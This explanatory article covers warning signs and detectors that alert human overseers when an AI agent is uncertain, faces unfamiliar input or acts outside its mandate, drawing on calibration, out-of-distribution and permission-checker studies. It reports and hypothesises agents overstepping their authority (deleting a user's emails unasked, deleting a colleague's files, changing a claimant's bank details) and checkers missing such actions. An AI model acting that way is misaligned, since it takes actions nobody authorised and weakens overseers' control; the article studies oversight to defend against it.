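# Standardized Visual Warning Signs for Human Overseers of AI

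## What a warning sign for an AI system has to do

A visual warning sign for an AI system is a display that appears when the system enters a state in which a person should check its work or stop it. A standardized sign looks the same on every product, so people who learn it on one can recognize it on another, as drivers do with stop signs. The sign is meant for the overseer, a person who is responsible for watching the AI system and able to check, correct or stop it.

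Three states matter to the overseer. A system is *uncertain* when its output has a substantial chance of being wrong, whether or not there is any doubt inside the machine. An input is *out of distribution* when it differs from the data developers used to train or test the system. A system is *outside its mandate* when it goes beyond the actions and purposes its owners authorised.

Other trades have used warning signs for more than a century. Cranor recounts in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* that researchers at Yale University studied the best colours for railway signals between 1904 and 1906, and that field tests followed before red, yellow and green became the standard in 1908. But Cranor adds that industry introduced most warnings with little or no scientific evaluation of whether they worked. Existing research mostly concerns product labels, alarms, browsers and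 vehicles, and how far it applies to someone watching an AI agent is often an open question.

### A benefits office with one overseer

In a hypothetical benefits office, one overseer watches an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The agent reads disability claims, gathers evidence, drafts decisions and sends payments.

Suppose an AI agent processes and pays claims. One claim comes with two medical letters that disagree about whether the claimant can work. The agent drafts a refusal that could easily be wrong, so the system is uncertain. Another claim arrives on a foreign hospital's form, a kind nobody included when testing the agent. That input is out of distribution. The agent may still get the claim right, but its test results are a poor guide to how often it will. Then the agent finds a newer account number in a claimant's email and changes the bank details on file. This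 is outside its mandate, because its owners authorized it to pay claims but not to change where the money goes.

Any of these states can occur without the others. The new account number may be correct, and a measure of confidence would then show no problem even though the agent had exceeded its authority. On the foreign form, the agent may be highly confident in a bad answer. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) lists both blind spots in novel situations and misplaced confidence among the reasons to distrust AI output. The states also require different responses. The overseer should read both letters in the first case and process the foreign form by hand in the second. If the bank details have been changed, the overseer should stop the payment and look for anything else the agent has altered. A single alarm for all three would leave the overseer to work out which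 response was needed.

A payment system that rejects every change of bank details from the agent is a better remedy than a sign, because it removes the hazard. Cranor notes that specialists in warnings treat them as a last resort, for hazards that designers cannot feasibly remove. Signs are for cases that an access rule will not easily catch, such as an agent opening medical records it is allowed to open, but for a purpose nobody gave it.

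### The parts of a sign

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined the basic terms in *Graphical symbols* (2025), a draft vocabulary. The final edition, *Graphical symbols* (2026), appeared in January 2026. A *sign* is the whole arrangement of symbols, text and shapes. A *symbol* is the figure inside it, and the *referent* is the idea or object the symbol stands for. In a safety sign, colour and shape together give a general message, and the symbol makes it specific. For example, a lightning bolt inside a yellow triangle, the general sign for a hazard, shows that the hazard is electrical.

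Many signs also carry a *signal word*, a fixed word for the level of hazard. The ISO draft defines the usual ones by bodily harm. DANGER is for an imminent hazard that may kill or seriously injure, WARNING is for a potential hazard that could do so, and CAUTION is for one that may cause minor or moderate injury. A wrongly refused benefit claim fits none of these definitions, though it may leave someone unable to pay the rent. Anyone who uses these words on an AI sign will have to stretch the definitions or write new ones.

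*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists four parts of a complete warning: a signal word, the hazard, the consequence of ignoring it, and an instruction for avoiding it. A warning about the conflicting letters might read "CAUTION. Medical letters disagree. This claim may be wrongly refused. Read both before deciding." A designer can drop any part that another part makes obvious. Much AI software would instead show "low confidence", which describes the hazard vaguely and omits the consequence and the instruction.

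The symbol is the harder part. Wogalter and colleagues report from earlier research that pictures work best for simple, concrete ideas and less well for abstract ones, and all three ideas the symbols must represent here are abstract. A drawing of a flame can stand for fire because it looks like fire, but no drawing looks like "unlike the test data".

### From detector to action

Even a well-designed sign prevents harm only if its detector, the measurement or rule that determines when the sign appears, triggers it. The overseer then has to notice the sign, understand it, believe it and act on it.

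The human steps come from the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed to explain why particular warnings fail. In the model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* lists the stages of processing within the receiver, in order: attention switch (noticing the warning), attention maintenance (staying with it long enough to take it in), comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour. A problem at any stage can block processing. The receiver's surroundings also affect it, including poor lighting, competing information and other people.

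| Link in the chain | Where it sits in C-HIP | One way it could break in the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| The detector fires | Before the message leaves the source | The agent's refusal scores 95% confidence, so no sign appears |
| The overseer notices | Attention switch and maintenance | The sign is a small amber dot among forty open claims |
| The overseer understands | Comprehension and memory | The overseer takes "new input type" to mean a new claimant |
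| The overseer believes | Beliefs and attitudes | The last six signs were false alarms |
| The overseer acts | Motivation and behaviour | The overseer has a quota to meet |

The detector needs a link of its own because AI differs from most products that warning researchers study. A maker of bleach knows that bleach is caustic and prints the label once. A sign on an AI agent can be accurate for one claim and wrong for the next, so a machine has to check it each time. Marai and colleagues observe that AI models do not inherently detect their own errors, so a detector that relies only on the model's own report may repeat its mistakes.

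Cranor, who adapted C-HIP to computer security, found two more gaps in it. One is interference, where an attacker or a technical fault can suppress a warning or fake a reassuring signal. In one demonstration, malicious web servers made browsers display the padlock icon when no secure connection existed. The other is capability, since people sometimes understand a warning but lack the ability to do the task. An overseer with no medical training may read both letters carefully and still be unable to tell which doctor is right.

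Suppose that each of the five links holds 90% of the time. If the links fail independently of one another, the chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

and about four in ten of the cases that needed a warning end without the right action. Independence is a strong assumption. An overseer at the end of a long shift may be prone to miss, misread and dismiss signs all on the same afternoon, and when failures bunch together like this, fewer cases suffer overall. Without the assumption, five links at 90% could give any success rate from 50%, if no two links ever fail on the same case, to 90%, if they always fail together.

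A warning sign cannot succeed more often than the least reliable step in the chain from detection to response, whether or not the steps fail independently. Suppose four steps each work 90% of the time, but overseers believe the sign only 20% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds about 13% of the time if the steps are independent, and at most 20% of the time if they are not. Perfecting the detector, the symbol and the stop button would not raise the success rate above 20%.

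*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008), a laboratory study of web browser warnings, shows people dropping out along the chain. The researchers had 60 people buy small items online, then sent them fake emails that claimed to be from Amazon and eBay. The emails linked to imitation login pages, which triggered a browser warning for 50 participants. The other ten, a control group, saw no warning. The study compared passive warnings, which people can ignore as they carry on, with active ones, which interrupt them and force a choice.

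Internet Explorer's passive warning was a small box that could take five seconds to appear and vanished if the user was typing. Two of the ten people due to see it never did, and three understood it. One left the site, and the other nine entered their details, as did nine of the ten in the control group. Internet Explorer's active warning filled the screen. All 19 people who reached it saw it, but only ten understood it and nine entered their details. Firefox's active warning stopped all 20 of its users from entering their details. Warnings often failed because people did not believe them. All but three of the people who ignored a warning said they did not trust it. One who did trust it noticed that the page offered a way to continue and "figured it couldn't be that bad".

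The Firefox figures also show that the chain is a simplification. Only 13 of those 20 people read the warning in full and 17 understood it, yet all 20 left. Cranor also cautions that the steps are not strictly linear and that people skip or repeat some of them. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning four or five times without reading it, decided that the website was broken, gave up and came to no harm. People can skip the middle steps and still do the right thing if the easiest action is also the safe one. In the claims office, keeping a payment on hold until the overseer releases it would make the easiest action safe.

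The participants were shoppers using 2007 browsers, in small groups that depended on which browser they already had. Overseers should be more likely to notice a warning because their job is to watch for trouble. But they may see the same sign many times a day, which could make them less likely to notice it, while the shoppers saw theirs only about twice.

### Warnings, disclaimers and labels

Many AI products already display a caution, usually a line saying that the system can make mistakes. That line has a different purpose from the signs discussed here. Cranor distinguishes *warnings*, which alert people to take immediate action against a hazard, from *notices*, which describe something so that people can judge it for themselves, and *status indicators*, which show which of a few conditions a system is in.

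A live warning appears because of what the system is doing now. A permanent disclaimer is a notice that appears beside every output, right or wrong, so it cannot help the overseer pick out the claim that needs checking. It also does not meet ISO's definition of a warning sign, which the EU's railway agency reproduces in its entry *Warning sign*, because the sign has to indicate a specific source of potential harm. Labels that mark content as AI-made, such as the European Union's icons for AI-generated content, are also notices, about origin. In the claims office, every draft decision is AI-made, so an origin label would appear on all of them.

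A status indicator, such as a confidence bar that is always on screen, can work as a warning if the overseer sees it drop and knows what to do. But it is passive, like the box that most of Egelman's participants missed or disregarded. Cranor advises interrupting people when the hazard is severe and their action is critical, and using something quieter for frequent, minor hazards, because people who are constantly interrupted learn to ignore serious warnings too.

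The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association, separates these functions in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. It asks for a label on all AI output, openness about a system's known limits, live information on the system's confidence and its ability to handle the current situation, and, in safety-critical uses, "salient and timely alerts" when a person must step in. Only the last two depend on the system's present state, and HFES proposes no symbol for either.

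In a 2026 case that Marai and colleagues describe, a German court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI-written search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users knew not to trust such information blindly, finding that readers had no indication that the content was unreliable. The case was about liability, so it is not evidence of how people respond to disclaimers, but it shows that one court did not accept general awareness that AI makes errors as a substitute for a warning about particular content.

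### No adopted sign so far

As of December 2026, no standards body appears to have adopted a sign for any of the three states. ISO 7010, the international register of safety signs, is the obvious place for one. Its eleventh amendment, ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2026), added 14 signs in March, including ones for ski helmets, avalanches and typhoon zones. The ninth, also titled *Graphical symbols*, covered loud sound, moving blades and moving gears. None of these signs concerns AI. ISO has a new edition in draft.

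A sign that serves a single trade could exist outside the ISO 7010 register. IEC and ISO keep symbols for equipment in a separate, password-protected database, *Graphical Symbols for Use on Equipment*, and vehicles, aviation and medicine have their own codes.

The register's format is useful in the meantime. Each entry states the referent, the function, the image content, the hazard and the behaviour the sign should cause. For the new sign about ski-pole straps, the hazard is a wrist or arm injury at the lift and the behaviour is releasing the strap. The claims office could fill in most of these fields for a changed bank account today, but it would have to leave the image blank. The hazard is money going to the wrong person, and the behaviour is stopping the payment. An entry does not prove that people understand the sign. ISO had no comprehension data for the ski-strap symbol, so it requires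 explanatory text beside the symbol unless manuals, instructions or training explain it.

The nearest standards project is an ISO/IEC technical specification on quantifying uncertainty in AI systems, registered in August 2024. BSI, the British standards body, lists terminology, methods, applications and requirements for uncertainty quantification among the contents. The specification would help whoever builds the detector, but it leaves open what the overseer should see when the detector fires.

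## Defining the three states and measuring them

The three AI states can follow the format of ISO's register of safety signs, which pairs each referent with the behaviour the sign should cause.

| State | Referent | Required action | What the detector compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | This answer has a substantial chance of being wrong | Check this answer | The model's probabilities or repeated answers, against its past record |
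| Out of distribution | This input is unlike those used to test the system | Do not trust the system on this input | The input, against a reference set of familiar inputs |
| Outside the mandate | Nobody authorized this action or its purpose | Stop the action | The action, against written permissions and the purpose of the task |

A single "AI risk" sign would be easier to draw and teach, but the overseer would have to guess which of these actions to take, and a wrong guess may do no good. With the foreign hospital form, for example, rereading the agent's draft may not help, because the agent may have misread the form the draft is based on.

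The states also overlap. An unfamiliar form may lower the model's confidence, and then two signs apply at once. An unfamiliar input combined with high confidence is more dangerous, because a detector that measures only confidence will not trigger a sign.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a University of York review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), explains how this can happen even where a system is supposed to work. It distinguishes a system's operational design domain, the conditions its developers designed and assured it for, from what the model has learned about that domain. For a self-driving car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have seen too few pictures of the sign to learn it. Training can also fail on a sign even when there was enough data.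 A rule that checks only whether the car is in Europe would catch the Chinese sign but miss the other two problems.

The review also cautions against using "out of distribution" to mean "unsafe". A system may handle a new situation well, but the evidence for its safety no longer covers what it is doing. "Not tested on this type of form" is therefore a more accurate warning than "error".

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

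A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. As *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) sets out, the probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × … × p(last token, given all earlier ones).

Suppose the claims agent gives every token in a draft a probability of 0.95. Multiplying these probabilities gives a ten-token draft a score of 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and a forty-token draft a score of 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13. The second draft looks much more doubtful only because it is longer. *LProp* (2026) lists the usual alternatives. One divides the logarithm of the draft's probability by the number of tokens, which would give both drafts the same score. Another, token entropy, averages how widely the model spreads its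 probability over the possible next tokens.

All of these scores depend on wording. "We refuse the claim" and "the claim does not qualify" have the same effect, but a model that divides its probability between them looks uncertain. Semantic entropy deals with this by comparing meanings. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), the researchers draw ten responses to the same request, group the equivalent ones and compute the entropy of the groups:

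H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of responses in group k, in the simplest version. If seven drafts refuse a claim and three approve it, H is about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 0.69 if they split evenly. The method costs ten runs per claim, and a model that makes the same mistake ten times scores 0.

An office can also ask the model to state how confident it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, point out that companies often withhold token probabilities from customers. An office using a commercial model may then have to choose between repeated sampling and stated confidence. Stated confidence takes little computation, but the number may depend partly on how the prompt asks for it.

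### Checking confidence against results

A confidence score has to be checked against how often the answers are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |confₖ − accₖ|.

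Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, confₖ is the mean confidence in the bin and accₖ is the share correct. If a bin holds 100 drafts with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 80 of them are correct, the gap is |0.95 − 0.80| = 0.15. If the office scored 500 drafts in total, this bin adds (100/500) × 0.15 = 0.03 to the ECE. An overseer who took the 95% literally would expect five wrong drafts in the bin rather than the actual twenty.

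In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps on hard problems. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open math problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The model stated its probability of solving each one, then attempted them. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly posed.

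| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (4.8%) | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5.3%) | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (17.6%) | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (37.5%) | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |

Weighting each gap by the number of problems gives an ECE of 0.513. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved nine. The design may exaggerate the overconfidence, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates will tend to pick those it overestimates its chances of solving.

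Still, the model was more likely to solve problems it was more confident about. Khaitan and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one. The model scored 0.714, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A sign that appears whenever confidence falls below some level depends on ranking, and one that displays a percentage also needs calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) illustrates how a model can be perfectly calibrated without ranking its answers at all. If a model is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but no threshold can separate its good answers from its bad ones. Good ranking with poor calibration is easier to fix. Given enough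 past results, an office could replace a raw score with the share of similar drafts that proved correct.

One detector can rank answers better than another but be less well calibrated. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. On one benchmark, the probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.62 and an ECE of 0.29, while semantic entropy had a better AUROC of 0.77 but a worse ECE of 0.45. On another benchmark, semantic entropy's AUROC was only 0.54, so a good result on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

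ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested stated confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions with 15 models, all older than the one in the mathematics study. They preferred the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, whereas ECE changes with the choice of bins. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence earns 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

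Difficulty probably explains part of the contrast between these two studies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a bad pattern for a warning sign, since hard claims need one most. An office also cannot rely on a model's published calibration and has to test the model on the office's own claims, including enough difficult ones.

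### When people disagree about the right answer

Calibration tests depend on someone knowing the right answer, but two competent assessors of a disability claim may read the same letters and reach different decisions. It would be useful if a model were at least more uncertain about those claims.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested this idea by training eight image classifiers and comparing them with people who had labelled the same test images. The images came from CIFAR-10H, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and FER+, a dataset of faces showing emotions. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the disagreement among people ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, all eight models gave the same label while people disagreed.

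A strict confidence threshold did not remove the contested images. On CIFAR-10H, 84% of the images had an average model confidence above 0.95. Human disagreement among those images averaged 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, not much below the 0.075 for the whole set.

These results are weaker evidence of errors than they may seem, because one dissenting vote among dozens was enough for an image to count as contested. The models got only eight wrong of the 5,044 contested CIFAR-10H images on which they agreed. They did worse on the faces, with 103 errors in 1,195. So low uncertainty often meant the model was right, even though people had disagreed.

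The claims office therefore has to choose what its "uncertain" sign means. It could mean that the draft is likely to be wrong or that assessors would disagree about the claim, and a detector for one may be poor at detecting the other. To test for disagreement, the office would need several assessors to decide the same sample of claims independently.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) builds on the standard version. Suppose the claims office has 99 decided claims that the developers did not use in training, and it wants the set to contain the right outcome 90% of the time.

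1. For each old claim, the office looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model gave the correct outcome little chance.
2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say that this is 0.80.
3. For a new claim, it keeps every outcome that scores 0.80 or less, meaning every outcome with a probability of at least 0.20.

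If the new claim is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places the score is no higher than the threshold, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold.

Suppose the model gives a claim a 0.55 chance of approval, a 0.40 chance of refusal and a 0.05 chance of needing more evidence. The set contains approval and refusal, so the "uncertain" sign appears and can name both. If the model gives another claim a 0.93 chance of approval, the set contains only approval and no sign appears.

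The 90% guarantee is an average over all claims, so accuracy on the claims without a sign could be lower. If half of the claims get two-member sets, which always contain the right outcome, the single-member sets could be right only 80% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. The office should check accuracy separately on the claims without a sign.

The guarantee also requires old and new claims to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new type of form breaks this assumption, and the overseer can break it too. In Noorani and colleagues' method, a person proposes a set of outcomes, and the AI then removes unlikely ones and adds any the person may have missed. The researchers note that people may change what they propose as they learn the AI's strengths, which changes the data. The online version of the method adjusts its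 thresholds each time the true answer arrives, but a claims office may not learn the true answer until an appeal months later, if at all.

### Inputs unlike the tested ones

Other measures of uncertainty are also unreliable guides to unfamiliar inputs. In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller that predicts the variance of its own movements. The variance helped to identify movements with large errors, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.59 (1 is perfect), but Lou and colleagues state that it does not certify safety on out-of-distribution inputs. The controller's signals gave an average of 1.54 seconds' warning before a failure, which may be enough time to press a stop button but is hardly enough to read a sentence.

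The simplest detector for unfamiliar inputs, the softmax baseline, uses the model's confidence anyway. A classifier computes a raw score z for each possible outcome, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The baseline flags an input when the model's largest outcome probability is low. It can miss unfamiliar inputs because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the outcomes the model can predict. If a foreign form produces a raw score of 6 for refusal and 1 for approval, the probability of refusal is exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.993, so no sign appears, even though the model may have misread the whole page. The baseline has still held up reasonably well. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of several detectors in which the softmax baseline was the best overall, though no detector was best on every dataset and model.

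A distance score looks at the input in another way. Inside the model, each input becomes a long list of numbers, called features, and similar inputs tend to have similar features. The developer runs familiar claims through the model and records the average feature list μ and the covariance matrix S, which describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new claim with features f is

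D = √[(f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ)].

The matrix S gives more weight to departures in directions where familiar claims rarely vary. Measuring the distance to the nearest familiar claims instead is simpler and requires no assumption about the shape of the data.

To set a threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs, the developer takes 1,000 familiar claims that were not used to compute μ and S, sorts them by increasing distance, and sets the threshold at the distance of the 950th. The other 50 would trigger the sign wrongly. The developer then tests the detector on unfamiliar claims, such as 200 foreign forms. If 60 of them fall below the threshold, the detector misses 30%. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing requirements that fix one error rate and specify the other, because a developer cannot test a request for "a robust OOD detector". An office may need a percentage other than 95% when it chooses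 its operating threshold.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a more basic objection to both detectors, arguing that they test whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction rather than whether it comes from a different source. A model that has learned to pick out diagnoses and dates may produce ordinary features from a foreign form, even if "unfit for work" has a different legal meaning in that country. The best distance measure also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which the developer cannot know beforehand. The paper concludes that some of the errors are irreducible. Hodge and colleagues also report that detectors still do worse on inputs that closely resemble familiar ones than on obviously strange ones.

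A detector that checks only inputs cannot find concept shift, the York review's term for cases where the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. If a new law changes who qualifies for a benefit, new claims will look the same as old ones, and the agent will decide them under the old rule. The office has to link the sign to the date of the law as well as to the distance score.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) defines out-of-distribution inputs as ones that differ significantly from the training data. This definition works for a classifier trained on images that anyone can inspect, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has trained on an enormous range of text, usually undisclosed. Such a model may well have seen foreign hospital forms, but the office needs to know whether anyone has tested the agent on them in this job. The reference set should therefore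 come from the tested domain, meaning the claims in the office's own evaluation, with their form types, languages and benefits. The threshold is valid only for that set and one version of the model, so the office must compute it again when either changes.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system that keeps the different measurements separate. It forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread inside a ship during refuelling and shows operators a map with confidence bounds. In the design, an input guard checks that sensor data are valid, and a separate monitor looks for inputs outside what the model has learned and informs a human supervisor. An emergency shutdown works independently of the AI. The confidence bounds were well calibrated on test data, but those data came from gas releases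 in an experimental channel rather than a ship, which is a good reason to have the separate monitor.

### Actions nobody authorized

An action can exceed the mandate without causing any harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete. The agent makes the list but also deletes some of the emails without her permission, though they were only promotions.

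To measure such behaviour, Zhang and colleagues wrote a contract for each test task that stated the instruction, the criteria for completing the task and the actions that would exceed the authority given. They based 286 tasks on 44 real cases and ran each task with 24 combinations of model, settings and software. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorized action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not. A detector that checks only for harm would miss the harmless unauthorized actions. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

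Exact permission rules are the most predictable detector. A rule that the agent may not edit bank details gives the same result every time, and anyone can read it. But rules apply to types of action and mostly don't account for purpose. The claims agent needs permission to open medical records, and that permission also covers records it has no reason to open. People also write rules too broadly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written their own rules for allowing commands. Many of these rules were so loose that they permitted practically anything.

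The alternative is a second AI model that judges whether an action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules let safe actions through and a second model examines the rest. On 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, this system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the second model had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

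People may do worse than the checker. In a later test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. They stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the checker stopped 89%. However, clearly dangerous commands are easier to catch than small oversteps, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the checkers in three coding agents did much worse, approving between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets (numbered work requests). The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the user's request did not say so. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved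 this. Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

Checkers can hardly be blamed for not enforcing an unwritten rule, so Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating which files the agent could change and whose they were. They then had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Coding agent | Unauthorized actions approved: original request | With the limits stated | Authorized actions blocked: original request | With the limits stated |
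|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas moving a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. Switching to a stronger checking model had not produced this improvement. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an unauthorized action in 384 runs. Writing down the mandate may therefore prevent more oversteps than a sign would catch. However, the limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. An office that writes its own will leave gaps, and the study did not test incomplete limits.

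The two kinds of checker also differ in what they should be allowed to read. A detector must not depend only on the supervised model's own report, which may repeat or excuse the original mistake. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's explanations from its checker, so that they cannot lead it to approve something. It also hides the results of the agent's searches and commands, because attackers can plant instructions in them. But those results may contain facts the checker needs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a command to cancel a job often gave only a number, and the job's owner appeared in an earlier search result. Checkers given the limits but not the results missed 60% of the unauthorized cancellations, compared with 4% when they could see the results. The study did not include planted instructions, so it does not show whether the gain is worth the risk. In the claims office, the checker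 could look up the claim number and the account on file in the office's database, without reading the agent's emails.

A system that mixes authority with risk can approve unauthorized actions, as the Codex results show. Its checker rated each action on both. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorized actions a low rating for authority. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible. A small payment with a changed account number could be approved in the same way, but the sign for an action outside the mandate should still appear.

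## Setting the alarm threshold

For the sign that marks actions outside the mandate, a *hit* is a warning about an unauthorized action, and a *miss* is an unauthorized action that gets no warning. A *false alarm* is a warning about an authorized action. Lowering the threshold, the score at which the sign appears, turns some misses into hits but also produces more false alarms.

Developers usually report the hit rate, the share of unauthorized actions that trigger a warning, and the false-alarm rate, the share of authorized actions that do. Overseers instead experience the alarm's predictive value, the share of warnings that are true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, suggest that people who work with an alarm get a fairly good sense of its predictive value but not of the two rates behind it.

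### Why most warnings can be false

Predictive value depends on the base rate, which is how common unauthorized actions are to begin with. Call the base rate b, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f. Out of N actions, bN are unauthorized and the detector catches hbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are authorized, and f(1 − b)N of those trigger a warning anyway. Dividing the true warnings by all warnings gives Bayes' rule:

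predictive value = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)].

Suppose the claims agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them outside its mandate, and the detector catches 90% of those. Each warning takes the overseer three minutes to check.

| | 2% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings per day | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms per day | 200 | 10 |
| All warnings per day | 209 | 19 |
| Predictive value | 4% | 47% |
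| Checking time | about 10 hours | about 1 hour |

Most of the warnings would be false because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to 9,990 authorized actions, while the 90% hit rate applies to only ten unauthorized ones. For half the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

With the same 90% hit rate and 2% false-alarm rate, warnings about a more common problem would be correct much more often. If 10% of the agent's draft decisions were wrong, 83% of the warnings about wrong drafts would be correct. An office therefore can't use the same threshold for its "uncertain" and "outside the mandate" signs and expect overseers to trust both equally.

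With the error rates of Anthropic's permission checker (0.4% of harmless actions blocked, 17% of real oversteps missed), the claims office would get about 48 warnings a day, and 17% of them would flag real oversteps.

Raising the threshold does not by itself move the office from the left column of the table to the right, because a higher threshold also loses hits. Signal detection theory describes the trade-off with a measure of sensitivity,

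d′ = z(h) − z(f),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.05 ≈ 3.3. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, d′ stays the same wherever the threshold is. Cutting the false-alarm rate of this detector to 0.1% would then reduce its hit rate to about 60%, and the office would miss four unauthorized actions a day instead of one. Getting 19 warnings a day without losing hits takes a better detector, or a clearer written mandate of the kind that reduced both errors in Yang and colleagues' tests.

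### The cry-wolf effect

People who get many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Getty and others in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range in four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where a red light marked containers of product that might be faulty. They could send a container for rework or let it pass, and they also did arithmetic to order chemicals. Everyone's alarm had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, which gave five groups with predictive values from 10% to 90%. Participants practised with feedback and then saw the true figures for their alarm.

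In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while the groups at 70% and 90% responded to almost all of theirs. Among the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, although they could not tell which were true.

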